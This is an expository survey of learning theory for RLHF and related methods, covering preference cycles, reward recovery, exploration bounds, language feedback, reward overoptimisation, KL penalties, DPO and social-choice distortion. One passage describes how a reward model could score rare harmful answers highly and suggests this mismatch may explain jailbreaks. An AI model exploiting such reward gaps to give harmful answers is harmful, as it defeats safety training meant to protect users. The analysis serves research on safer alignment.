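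Counting how many rivals each option beats also gives a winner, but that winner can change when someone adds a copy of an existing option. In rock-paper-scissors with two identical copies of scissors, rock beats two options and comes first, even though it always loses to paper. The von Neumann winner divides the probability for scissors between the two copies and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. This is useful for chatbots, which often produce several nearly identical answers.

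To learn such a mixture, Dudík and colleagues run two copies of a standard bandit algorithm against each other and treat each win as a reward for one copy and a loss for the other. If the best action depends on the context, regret can be measured against N policies, and with K actions it is of order √(KT ln N) over T rounds. In search engine data, Condorcet winners became rarer as the number of ranking methods grew. The von Neumann winner usually consisted of one or three methods, and never more than five in over a million cases.

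A reward model cannot represent a cycle, because no numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that cycles are the only obstacle to representing what the majority prefers in each pair. They also studied raters who draw their rankings at random from a standard probability model. With three raters and n answers, the chance that one answer beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√n, as long as no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than the rest. That condition is more likely to hold for requests for a poem than for questions with one right answer. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, avoids the problem by training a language model towards a von Neumann winner.

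### Turning comparisons back into rewards

If people's choices do follow a hidden reward, a learner can often recover the reward and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, built an interface that does this. The algorithm acts in an environment and requests a reward for each trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of situations and actions. The interface responds as follows:

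1. At the start, it runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory as a reference. It also keeps a set of all the reward functions that might be true.
2. When the algorithm requests a reward, the interface checks whether the remaining functions nearly agree on how much better the new trajectory is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, it has people compare the two trajectories many times, and converts the share of wins into a reward difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 73% share means a difference of 1.
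4. It discards the reward functions that no longer fit the answers.

The algorithm needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons it needs does not grow with the amount of interaction, but depends on the eluder dimension of the set of reward functions. This is the length of the longest list of trajectories in which no trajectory's reward can be predicted from the rewards of those before it, because two functions in the set nearly agree on all the earlier trajectories but differ on that one.

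The guarantee requires that the true reward function be in the set and that the algorithm tolerate small errors in the rewards. The learner must also know the link function, which turns a reward difference into a win probability, and the slope of this function must be at least some α > 0 over the whole range of differences.

Wang and colleagues proved that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link function is unknown, or if people always choose the better option. Choices without errors show which result is better, but not by how much. Suppose one plan always leads to a fair result, while another is equally likely to lead to an excellent or a terrible one. Someone who never errs will always rank excellent above fair and fair above terrible. These rankings don't show whether the value of fair is more than halfway from terrible to excellent, which determines the better plan.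 If people sometimes err, the frequency of their errors shows how large the differences are.

When no reward function explains people's preferences, Wang and colleagues train two copies of the learner against each other, each trying to produce the behavior people prefer. This finds an approximate von Neumann winner, a policy that people prefer to any other at least about half the time.

### Large differences in reward

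When one answer is far better than the other, errors are too rare to be useful for estimating the reward gap. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the worse answer wins 0.67% of the time at a gap of 5 and 0.25% at a gap of 6, so the learner needs many comparisons to distinguish the two gaps. The table gives the number needed to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.2.

| True reward gap | How often the worse answer wins | Comparisons needed |
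|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 238 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 3,760 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | about 551,000 |

When the reward gap is large, the learner needs to see the worse answer win about 25 times, and each extra point in the gap makes these wins about e ≈ 2.7 times rarer. Wang and colleagues' bound contains the factor 1/α², which is about 22,600 if gaps can reach 5 and about 485 million if they can reach 10. Early guarantees for online RLHF, in which people compare new answers during training, also grew exponentially with the reward range R. Some researchers conjectured that this growth was unavoidable.

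Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, proved otherwise. They traced the problem to the choice of opponent. If people compare a policy's answers with those of a weak starting model, the policy soon wins almost every time, and the results no longer show how to improve it. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent in stages:

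1. Use the starting model as the first opponent.
2. Train a policy to beat the opponent as often as possible, with a bonus that encourages it to try answers that might win more often.
3. Make the trained policy the next opponent, and repeat about R times.

If the best answer almost always beats the opponent, a policy that wins 95% of the time has answers about 3 points better than the opponent's. Each stage therefore improves the policy substantially without measuring large gaps exactly. Once the policy's answers are at most 1 point better than the opponent's, any remaining shortfall in reward is at most 20R times the shortfall in win probability. Earlier proofs had a factor of order e^R in place of 20R.

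The total number of comparisons is of order dR⁷ ln N/ε², up to logarithmic factors, for N candidate reward functions and a preference model with d parameters. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only for ranges R above about 21, and smaller than e^(2R) only for ranges above about 7. Ranges this large arise when a question has one correct answer and people almost never prefer a wrong one. The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the best policy is not too far from the starting model.

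In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a reward model replaced human raters. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on new prompts, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for repeated direct preference optimisation. These gains are small, but another test supports the explanation about opponents. Chen and colleagues trained one policy on comparisons between its own answers and another on comparisons with the starting model's answers. After two rounds, both beat the starting model about 87% of the time, but the first had an average reward of −3.35 and the second −4.09.

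*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also measures regret in win probabilities to avoid the exponential factor. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) avoids the factor in another way, but its regret grows faster than √T when there is a KL penalty. The paper conjectures that the factor can't be removed without some faster growth of this kind.

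*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that a learner under a KL penalty can have regret that grows only with powers of log T, even without an exploration bonus. The bound grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, but this happens with numerical rewards too, so the exponential factor isn't due to the use of comparisons.

### Learning from written comments

A comment can say much more than either a comparison or a score, but it is harder to describe mathematically. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, model a learner that chooses an action in each round and receives a comment on it. The action also has a reward, which the learner never sees. Their model has two main parts:

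- A hypothesis is a text that describes the task fully enough to fix the reward of every action and the comments it would attract. One example is a description of a user's taste in films.
- A verifier takes an action, a comment and a hypothesis, and returns a loss between 0 and 1. The loss is zero if the hypothesis is consistent with the comment. If a user complains that a film was too sad, the hypothesis that this user loves tragedies gets a positive loss.

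The learner must be able to work out the rewards that each hypothesis implies, and the true hypothesis must be among the candidates. Comments may be noisy, as long as the true hypothesis has the lowest expected loss.

The transfer eluder dimension adapts the eluder dimension to measure how much the comments reveal about the rewards. It is the length of the longest list of actions in which each action's reward could still be a surprise after comments on all the earlier actions. If the comments can distinguish any two hypotheses that imply different rewards, and the loss is suitably scaled, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary one, so by this measure learning from such comments is no harder than learning from rewards.

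It can also be exponentially easier. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem has L steps, with |S| possible choices for each, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last column gives the order of magnitude for 6 steps with 10 choices each.

| Feedback on an attempt | Transfer eluder dimension | With L = 6 and \|S\| = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | Order \|S\|^L | 1,000,000 |
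| The position of the first wrong step | Order \|S\| · L | 60 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | Order L | 6 |
| The complete correct solution | Constant | 1 |

With only the reward, the learner may have to try nearly every combination. If it learns that the first mistake is in step 3, it can keep steps 1 and 2 and try something else for step 3, so it solves the problem one step at a time. Comparisons based on this reward would help little, because almost any two attempts are both wrong and receive the same reward. They would help more if the rater preferred the attempt that got further before its first mistake.

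Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, which discards hypotheses that fit the comments poorly. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes that action. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. Its regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) and to the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, up to factors that depend on the set of hypotheses. If the verifier's loss has a suitable form, such as squared error, the T^(3/4) factor improves to √T.

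In practice, a language model has to propose the hypotheses and score the actions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, HELiX played Battleship and Minesweeper better than the same model did when it reasoned its way to a single action. These tests do not show how well the verifier would work with people's comments on open-ended tasks.

The transfer eluder dimension can also overstate how hard a task is. If a comment names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the other actions, the dimension may be infinite even though the task is trivial. HELiX handles this case well because it stops exploring as soon as one action is best under all its hypotheses.

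Systematic mistakes in the comments are more serious. If a commenter keeps marking a correct step as wrong, HELiX may discard the true hypothesis, and it never restores a discarded hypothesis.

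## Optimising a reward fitted to human comparisons

A reward model can fit nearly all the comparisons it was trained on and still produce a policy that gives bad answers. Policy training searches for the answers with the highest scores, and some scores are high only because the data contain too few comparisons to correct them. The theorems below describe how this error passes from the comparisons to the fitted reward and then to the trained policy. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with one hidden reward and that no labels are flipped.

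### From comparisons to a reward

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are linear in known features. A list of d numbers, such as the output of a language model's second-to-last layer, describes each answer, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. As in ordinary RLHF, the learner estimates the weights by picking those that make the n recorded choices most likely.

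Let gᵢ be the true reward gap between the two answers in comparison i, and ĝᵢ the fitted gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((1/n) Σᵢ (ĝᵢ − gᵢ)²) ≤ C · √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) / γ,

where C is a constant, G is the largest gap that the model allows, and γ = 1/(2 + e^G + e^(−G)). The proof compares the average loss at the fitted weights with the average loss at the true ones:

1. At the true weights, the slope of the loss comes only from the randomness of people's choices. Its size, suitably measured, is of order √(d/n).
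2. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction in which the compared answers differ.
3. The fitted weights have the lowest loss, so they can't be further from the true weights than the slope divided by the curvature.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the error. The factor γ is 0.197 if gaps can reach 1 but 0.0066 if they can reach 5, because large gaps produce few informative errors.

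The left-hand side averages over only the compared pairs. If both answers in every pair had the same length, the data would contain no information about how much people care about length, so the fitted weight on length could be anything. The linear form also matters, because for non-linear rewards Zhu and colleagues' bound includes a term that does not shrink as the data grow.

### An answer compared once

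A fitted reward can be accurate on average and still fail to identify the best answer, as an example from *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. A beats B about 731 times, so the fitted reward correctly places A about 1 point above B. But C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison, and if it does, the fitted reward ranks C above A.

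Suppose C wins. Raising C's fitted reward always makes this result more likely, and C appears in no other comparison, so the best fit gives C an infinite reward. If the developer restricts rewards to the range from 0 to 6, the fitted rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C. The fitted gap between C and A is wrong by 6, but that pair accounts for only one of the 1,001 comparisons, so the root-mean-square error over all of them is 0.19. But a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses C, whose true reward is zero.

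If raters kept drawing pairs from the same distribution, they would eventually compare C often enough to correct its score. But the 2023 paper shows that a larger dataset does not help if there is always some answer that raters have hardly compared. In its four-answer example, raters compare one pair n − 1 times and another pair once. The policy that maximises the fitted reward then falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large n is. Language models can produce so many different answers that rarely compared ones are hard to avoid.

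### Penalising uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues fix this with pessimism. The learner keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, rates each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and chooses the policy with the highest rating.

In a simplified calculation, C would have had less than a 5% chance of winning if its reward were more than 2.94 points below A's. Its one win therefore shows with 95% confidence only that C is at most 2.94 points worse than A. The 1,000 other comparisons show that B is at most about 1.12 points worse than A. Relative to A, the pessimistic ratings are 0 for A, −1.12 for B and −2.94 for C, so the learner picks A.

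The calculation needs a reference answer because comparisons only show differences between answers, and a bad reference can make it fail. If C is the reference, A gets a very low rating because it lost their only direct comparison, so the learner picks C. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference. Here those are the features of A, which is in every comparison.

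The policy that pessimism chooses falls short of the best policy by at most the error bound above, times a constant and a coverage factor. The factor is larger when the data cover the difference between the best policy and the reference less well. If raters compared an answer only with the reference, and did so in a share s of all comparisons, its factor is 1/√s, which is about 1 for B and 32 for C. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method falls short by at least a constant times the product of the coverage factor and √(d/n).

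The same guarantee holds if any other policy replaces the best one, so the learner does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well. It may still miss an excellent answer that raters hardly tested. For example, the pessimistic learner would have chosen A even if C had been the best of the three.

More comparisons would fix that as well. With 11 comparisons of A and C instead of one, the chance that C wins most of them falls from 27% to about 5%. Zhu and colleagues note that their bound can guide which comparisons to collect, by showing which pairs the data cover worst. *Iterative Data Smoothing* instead gradually replaces the recorded choices with the model's own predictions. The model learns frequently compared pairs before their labels change much, while the label of a pair compared only once moves toward the model's prediction before it has much effect.

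Exact pessimism is hard to compute when the reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF serves as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy close to answers that the data cover.

### Low error with high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a small error in the reward guarantees a good policy, whatever method produced the reward model. They measure the error as the average difference between the fitted and true rewards on the training distribution D, divided by the range of the true reward. They scale regret so that it is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. For a given error ε and regret L, they call D safe if optimising every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

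They first show that if D gives every possible action in every situation a nonzero probability, then for any L there is an ε small enough to make D safe. As the error shrinks, the fitted reward approaches the true one everywhere, until both have the same best policies.

But the error may have to be tiny. Fluri and colleagues show that an error of at most p · L/√2 is sufficient, where p is the probability of the rarest action under D, and that this bound cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. If the rarest action has a probability of one in a billion and L is 0.1, the condition requires an error of at most about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, which no test set of realistic size could confirm.

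The second result fixes ε first. D is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the actions that policy takes have total probability below ε under D. A reward model can then give these actions the top score and be right about everything else. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper describes a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data contain many refusals and many harmful answers in ordinary English, but hardly any harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model that scores such answers highly has almost no measured error, and training the chatbot on that reward may lead it to give them.

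Adding examples of one bad policy's behaviour to the data can still leave another's rare. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same situation. The shares of the data that match each policy add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has a share of at most ε. Fluri and colleagues conclude that every data distribution is then unsafe. For an error ε of 0.1%, a thousand such policies are enough.

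They proved similar results for training that penalises moving away from the starting policy. If the starting policy is not already optimal under the penalised true reward, a small enough reward error guarantees that training improves on it. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, D is still unsafe if it assigns low enough probability to the actions of a worst-case policy. In the RLHF version, people compare answers drawn from the starting model, and the penalty is the usual KL term. The data are unsafe if, for every prompt, there is a bad answer that the starting model is unlikely enough to give.

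These are worst-case results, so a distribution counts as unsafe if it allows one bad reward model, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, but they leave open how often it is the cause.

### How much the KL penalty protects

The strength of the penalty determines how much an error in the reward can change the policy. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have fitted rewards of 1, 0 and 6. We assume the starting model produces them as often as they appear in the comparisons (50%, 49.95% and 0.05% respectively). The trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · e^(r/τ).

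| Penalty weight τ | Share of answer C | Average fitted reward | Average true reward | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9.8% | 1.25 | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 38% | 2.79 | 0.49 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5.75 | 0.04 | 43 |

As the penalty weakens, the fitted reward keeps rising, but the true reward rises at first and then collapses. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton observed the same rise and fall when they optimised language models against learned rewards.

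The last column comes from Tang, Chen and He's *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026). Their coverage coefficient is √(Σ π(y)²/D(y)), where π(y) is the policy's probability of answer y and D(y) is the answer's share of the reward model's training data. They proved that the policy's average fitted reward differs from its average true reward by at most this coefficient times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data.

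In the table, that error is 0.134, because C is wrong by 6 points but makes up only 0.05% of the answers. For τ = 0.5, the bound is 43 × 0.134 ≈ 5.7, and the fitted reward is 5.7 too high. For τ = 2, the bound is 0.14 and the actual difference is 0.05.

The result requires the coefficient to be finite and every answer the policy can give to have nonzero probability in the training data. It covers changes in both the prompts and the answers, and the coefficient is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. The main practical difficulty is that the root-mean-square error cannot be estimated from comparisons alone, because they give information only about differences in reward.

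Developers estimate the penalty from sampled answers and often clip the most extreme values of ln(π/π_ref) to reduce noise. Tang and colleagues also analyse this clipping, which changes the objective however many samples developers use. To minimise their bound, developers would clip a smaller share of values as the evaluation sample grows. The share is about 4.4% with 10,000 prompts, four answers each and 95% confidence.

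The protection the penalty gives also depends on the range of the reward model's scores. If scores differ by at most R, the formula for the trained policy implies that no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(R/τ). With R = 5 and τ = 1, this factor is 148, so an answer that starts at one in a billion stays below one in 6 million. With τ = 0.1, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to give any protection. Fluri and colleagues' negative result for RLHF allows the reward model to give rare answers arbitrarily high scores.

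### Faster learning under a penalty

A KL penalty can also reduce the amount of data that learning requires. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the learner believes that one is better by 0.1. Without a penalty, it would choose that answer every time. With a penalty of weight τ = 1, it chooses that answer 52.5% of the time, and the penalised objective falls short of its maximum by 0.00125. Halving the learner's error quarters this loss. Since statistical errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

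Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, determined the exact rate for tasks with many steps. Let K be the number of pairs of a situation and an action, and H the effective number of steps that matter. Up to logarithmic factors, coming within ε of the best penalised policy takes

K · H³/(ε · max(ε, τ)) samples,

plus a term of order K · H. Without a penalty, the corresponding number is K · H³/ε². For τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the penalty therefore saves a factor of 100. Liu also proved that no learner can do better, even one that chooses where to sample, as long as ε is at most of order H and H²/τ. Beyond that range the penalty can be so strong that the starting policy is already close enough to the optimum, and the learner needs no data.

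The saving applies only if the goal is the penalised policy itself. A learner that uses the penalty to find the best unpenalised policy has to make τ about as small as ε/H, up to a logarithmic factor, and then needs on the order of 1/ε² samples again.

Liu assumes that the learner knows the rewards and can sample the outcome of any action in any situation. Neither assumption holds in RLHF, where the reward is estimated from human comparisons and some answers may be missing from the data. The fast rate is therefore a reason to expect efficient training, but it doesn't show that the reward is right.

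### Coverage collapse

Training can go wrong even if the reward is exactly right. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a policy produces a best answer during training. It measures this with response coverage, the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce one, so lower is better. Unlike the coverage factors above, which describe the feedback data, response coverage describes the policy.

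They analysed REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which proximal policy optimisation developed. Each update changes the log-weight of an answer in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average, so common answers move faster than rare ones. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 17% of the time, a good answer 70% and a bad one 13%, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the log-weight of the best answer rises in proportion to 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.034, while that of the good answer rises in proportion to 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The average reward rises, but the best answer becomes slightly rarer, and its log-weight rises less in the next update.

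One such step does little harm, but the losses can compound. For any target shortfall ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues constructed a task with one prompt in which the starting model takes at most 6 attempts on average to give a best answer, so 17 attempts would include one with at least 95% probability. REINFORCE reaches the target only after passing through a policy that takes e^(c/√ε) attempts on average, for some constant c, and the number of updates it takes grows at least in proportion to that figure. The average reward rises even while the probability of a best answer is collapsing. The result holds for any learning rate up to 1/5 and any strength of KL penalty, even when the updates are exact and have no sampling noise.

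The KL penalty does not prevent the policy from dropping the best answer, because doing so increases the penalty only slightly. If the best answer starts with probability one in six and falls to zero while the others grow by the same factor, the KL term is only ln(6/5) ≈ 0.18. A policy can come close to the highest reward only if the penalty's weight τ is small, of order ε, and with τ = 0.01 the penalty for dropping the best answer is less than 0.002. A stronger penalty would keep the answer but also keep the policy close to the starting model.

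Huang and colleagues address this by training in rounds, with a strong penalty that keeps the policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the original model. If each round finds its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π_ref · e^(t·r/τ), and its shortfall is at most τ ln(c₀)/t, where c₀ is the starting model's response coverage. With c₀ = 6 and τ = 1, 36 rounds bring the shortfall below 0.05. If each round only approximates its optimum, but closely enough, 50 rounds suffice, and for most prompts the policy's probability of giving a best answer never falls below half the starting model's.

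The paper's full guarantee on samples and updates requires that training adjust only the weights on fixed features, that the reward be linear in the same features, and that each answer count as a single action. Under these conditions, simplified versions of proximal policy optimisation with resets need on the order of 1/ε³ updates on the task that takes REINFORCE exponentially long. The training methods for the DeepSeek and Kimi models also reset their references, so the theory may help explain why these methods work.

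Resets create a problem if the reward is wrong. Huang and colleagues do not consider this case because they take the reward as given. By their formula, t exact rounds with penalty τ produce the same policy as one round with penalty τ/t. In the three-answer example, two rounds at τ = 1 produce the policy in the bottom row of the table, where 95% of the answers are C. Resetting suits rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is correct. With a reward fitted to comparisons, developers would need new comparisons of the current policy's answers between resets.

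### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, has the same problems. With no limit on rewards, C's single win pushes C's implied reward, τ ln(π/π_ref), towards infinity, and the fitted policy gives C all the probability, whatever the value of τ. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses this kind of failure, but its bound on the estimation error grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of answers. Online DPO collects comparisons between the current policy's answers during training, but it keeps the original model as its reference, so Huang and colleagues consider it prone to coverage collapse.

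*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 73% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, but no set of rewards fits them exactly. Under the model, a 73% win rate means a reward gap of 1 point, so the first two preferences put A 2 points above C, and A should then beat C 88% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict 66%, 66% and 80%. Such inconsistencies can arise when raters want different things.

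To measure them, Wills and colleagues convert each preference probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and add the log-odds around a triangle of answers, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. The sum is always zero under the Bradley-Terry model, but here it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The triangle-curl, I, is the average of this sum squared over random triples of answers.

They proved that the excess loss, meaning how far DPO's average loss exceeds the lowest possible, is at most the sum of three terms:

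- an approximation error, which a larger network can reduce
- an estimation error, which depends on the number of comparisons and the complexity of the network
- I/24, which neither a larger network nor more data can reduce

If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the inconsistency also gives a lower bound of δ²I/6 on the excess loss. The upper bound assumes that both answers in a comparison are independent draws from the same distribution, that the ideal scores vary smoothly, and that the fitted scores have a fixed limit. It also excludes pairs on which people always make the same choice, since their log-odds would be infinite.

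A small excess loss does guarantee good predictions of people's choices. The accuracy is below the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss), which is about 14 percentage points for an excess loss of 0.01. In the example above, the compromise loses no accuracy, because it still predicts the majority's choice for every pair.

However, accurate predictions don't guarantee good answers. Under DPO, a comparison counts as correct if training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one 10%, and training reduces these to 0.5% and 1%. The comparison counts as correct because the good answer has become more likely relative to the bad one, but the model now gives the good answer half as often. The 9.5 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to other answers, which raters may never have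 seen.

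## People who disagree: what pooled comparisons can recover

Even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, the pooled choices of people with different tastes usually do not. Suppose 30% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other 70% value A at 0 and B at 0.2. A has the higher average utility, 0.30 against 0.14. Each user prefers one answer to another with probability σ(β × utility gap), where the temperature β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 10, the first group almost never picks B and the second picks it 88% of the time, so B wins about 62% of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons ranks B above A, no matter how many are collected.

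The error arises because a choice gives little information about how strongly a person prefers one answer to the other. The first group's utility gap is five times as large as the second's, but its members pick their preferred answer nearly 100% of the time, compared with 88% for the second group. Calling this an error assumes that different people's utilities are on a common scale and can be averaged. The results on average utility below make the same assumption, and also assume that β is the same for everyone.

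### The ranking that one reward model learns

With more than two answers, the fitted reward follows a voting rule from the 18th century, named after Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random answer from the comparison data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted rewards rank answers exactly by Borda score. It assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score:

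1. At the best fit, raising or lowering one answer's reward slightly doesn't change the likelihood. This happens only if the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one, which is its Borda score.
2. The predicted average win rate rises with the answer's reward.
3. A higher Borda score therefore always goes with a higher reward.

Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. They also depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 72% and B to C 80%. If all pairs are equally common, A wins 63.5% of its comparisons and B 62.5%, so A ranks first. If the data also contain an exact copy of C, the figures become 66.3% and 68.3%, and B ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others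 in the data, so the two copies of C would share the weight of one. Developers then have to decide which answers count as similar.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the damage by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers when given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had. In the opening example, choosing B gives a ratio of 0.30/0.14 ≈ 2.1.

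Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each comparison comes from a new user. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can then guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 5.0 at β = 10. Their proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no information at all. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. One of them, the favourite, is worth 1 to 4.76% of users and nothing to the rest. Each of the other 99 is worth nothing to that minority and 0.01 to everyone else.

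When the favourite is compared with another answer, the minority almost always picks the favourite and the majority picks it 47.5% of the time, so overall it wins 0.0476 + 0.9524 × 0.475 = 50% of the time. Every other pair also splits evenly. The data therefore look the same whichever of the 100 answers is the favourite, so any given method has at least one possible favourite that it would choose with probability at most 1%. The favourite's average utility is 0.0476 and that of every other answer is 0.0095, so in that case the method achieves about 4.8 times less average utility than it could have. With more answers and a smaller utility for the majority, the ratio approaches 5.0.

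### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy within the same KL limit, and it does this without fitting a reward. Without the KL limit, this policy is the von Neumann winner.

The proof by Gölz and colleagues relies on how strongly utility affects choices. At β = 10, a tiny gap in utility shifts the win rate by 2.5 per unit of utility, while a gap of 1 shifts it by only 0.5. The rest takes three steps:

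1. For any user and any answers x and y, the probability of preferring x, minus one half, is at most 2.5 × (utility of x) − 0.5 × (utility of y).
2. The same inequality holds for averages over users, and for policies that choose answers at random.
3. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. So 2.5 times its own average utility is at least 0.5 times the highest, and the ratio is at most 5.

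The guarantee holds for any starting model, any KL limit and any way of sampling pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. It also holds with a KL penalty instead of a limit, if the resulting policy is compared only with policies that stay at least as close to the starting model as it does.

Without a KL limit, RLHF chooses the answer with the highest Borda score. The same inequality bounds its distortion, but the proof uses it twice because Borda scores compare two answers only through their results against others. The resulting bound is therefore the square of the bound for Nash learning.

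| β | How often a user prefers an answer worth 0 to one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning, the lowest possible | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true figure for RLHF is between the last two columns. For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the best possible figure. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank chatbots by the same kind of fit, so their top model may also be much less useful on average than the best one.

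These are worst cases, and Nash learning doesn't correct every mistake. In the opening example it also chooses B, which wins 62% of comparisons. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that Nash learning does much better when people nearly agree. Suppose users would get an average utility of 0.80 if each received their own favourite answer, and 0.78 from the best single policy. At β = 10, Nash learning then loses at most four times the difference of 0.02, so it delivers at least 0.70. The best single policy's utility is therefore at most 1.11 times that of Nash learning, compared with 5 times in the worst case.

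### RLHF with a KL limit

A KL limit can make RLHF far worse. Gölz and colleagues constructed cases in which its distortion grows exponentially with β. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, which is equivalent to RLHF in their model. With β = 10, such a case could look like this:

| Answer | Value to 99.97% of users | Value to the other 0.03% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
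| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.9997 |

Z appears in the comparison data 20,000 times as often as X or Y, so nearly every comparison involving X or Y is against Z. X beats Z only 2.7 times in 10,000, and Y beats Z 3.5 times in 10,000 because of the small minority. The reward model therefore ranks Y above X.

This would do no harm if the policy could answer Z. But suppose the starting model gives X and Y about half the time each, and Z so rarely that the KL limit effectively rules it out. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to Y, although X's average utility is more than 300 times Y's. If raters choose the two answers in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any β.

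When people are asked directly, they prefer X to Y 73% of the time, so Nash learning would choose X. However, at these sampling rates only about 1 comparison in 200 million is between X and Y. The guarantee for Nash learning assumes there is enough data to estimate even this win rate, so in practice it would need different data too.

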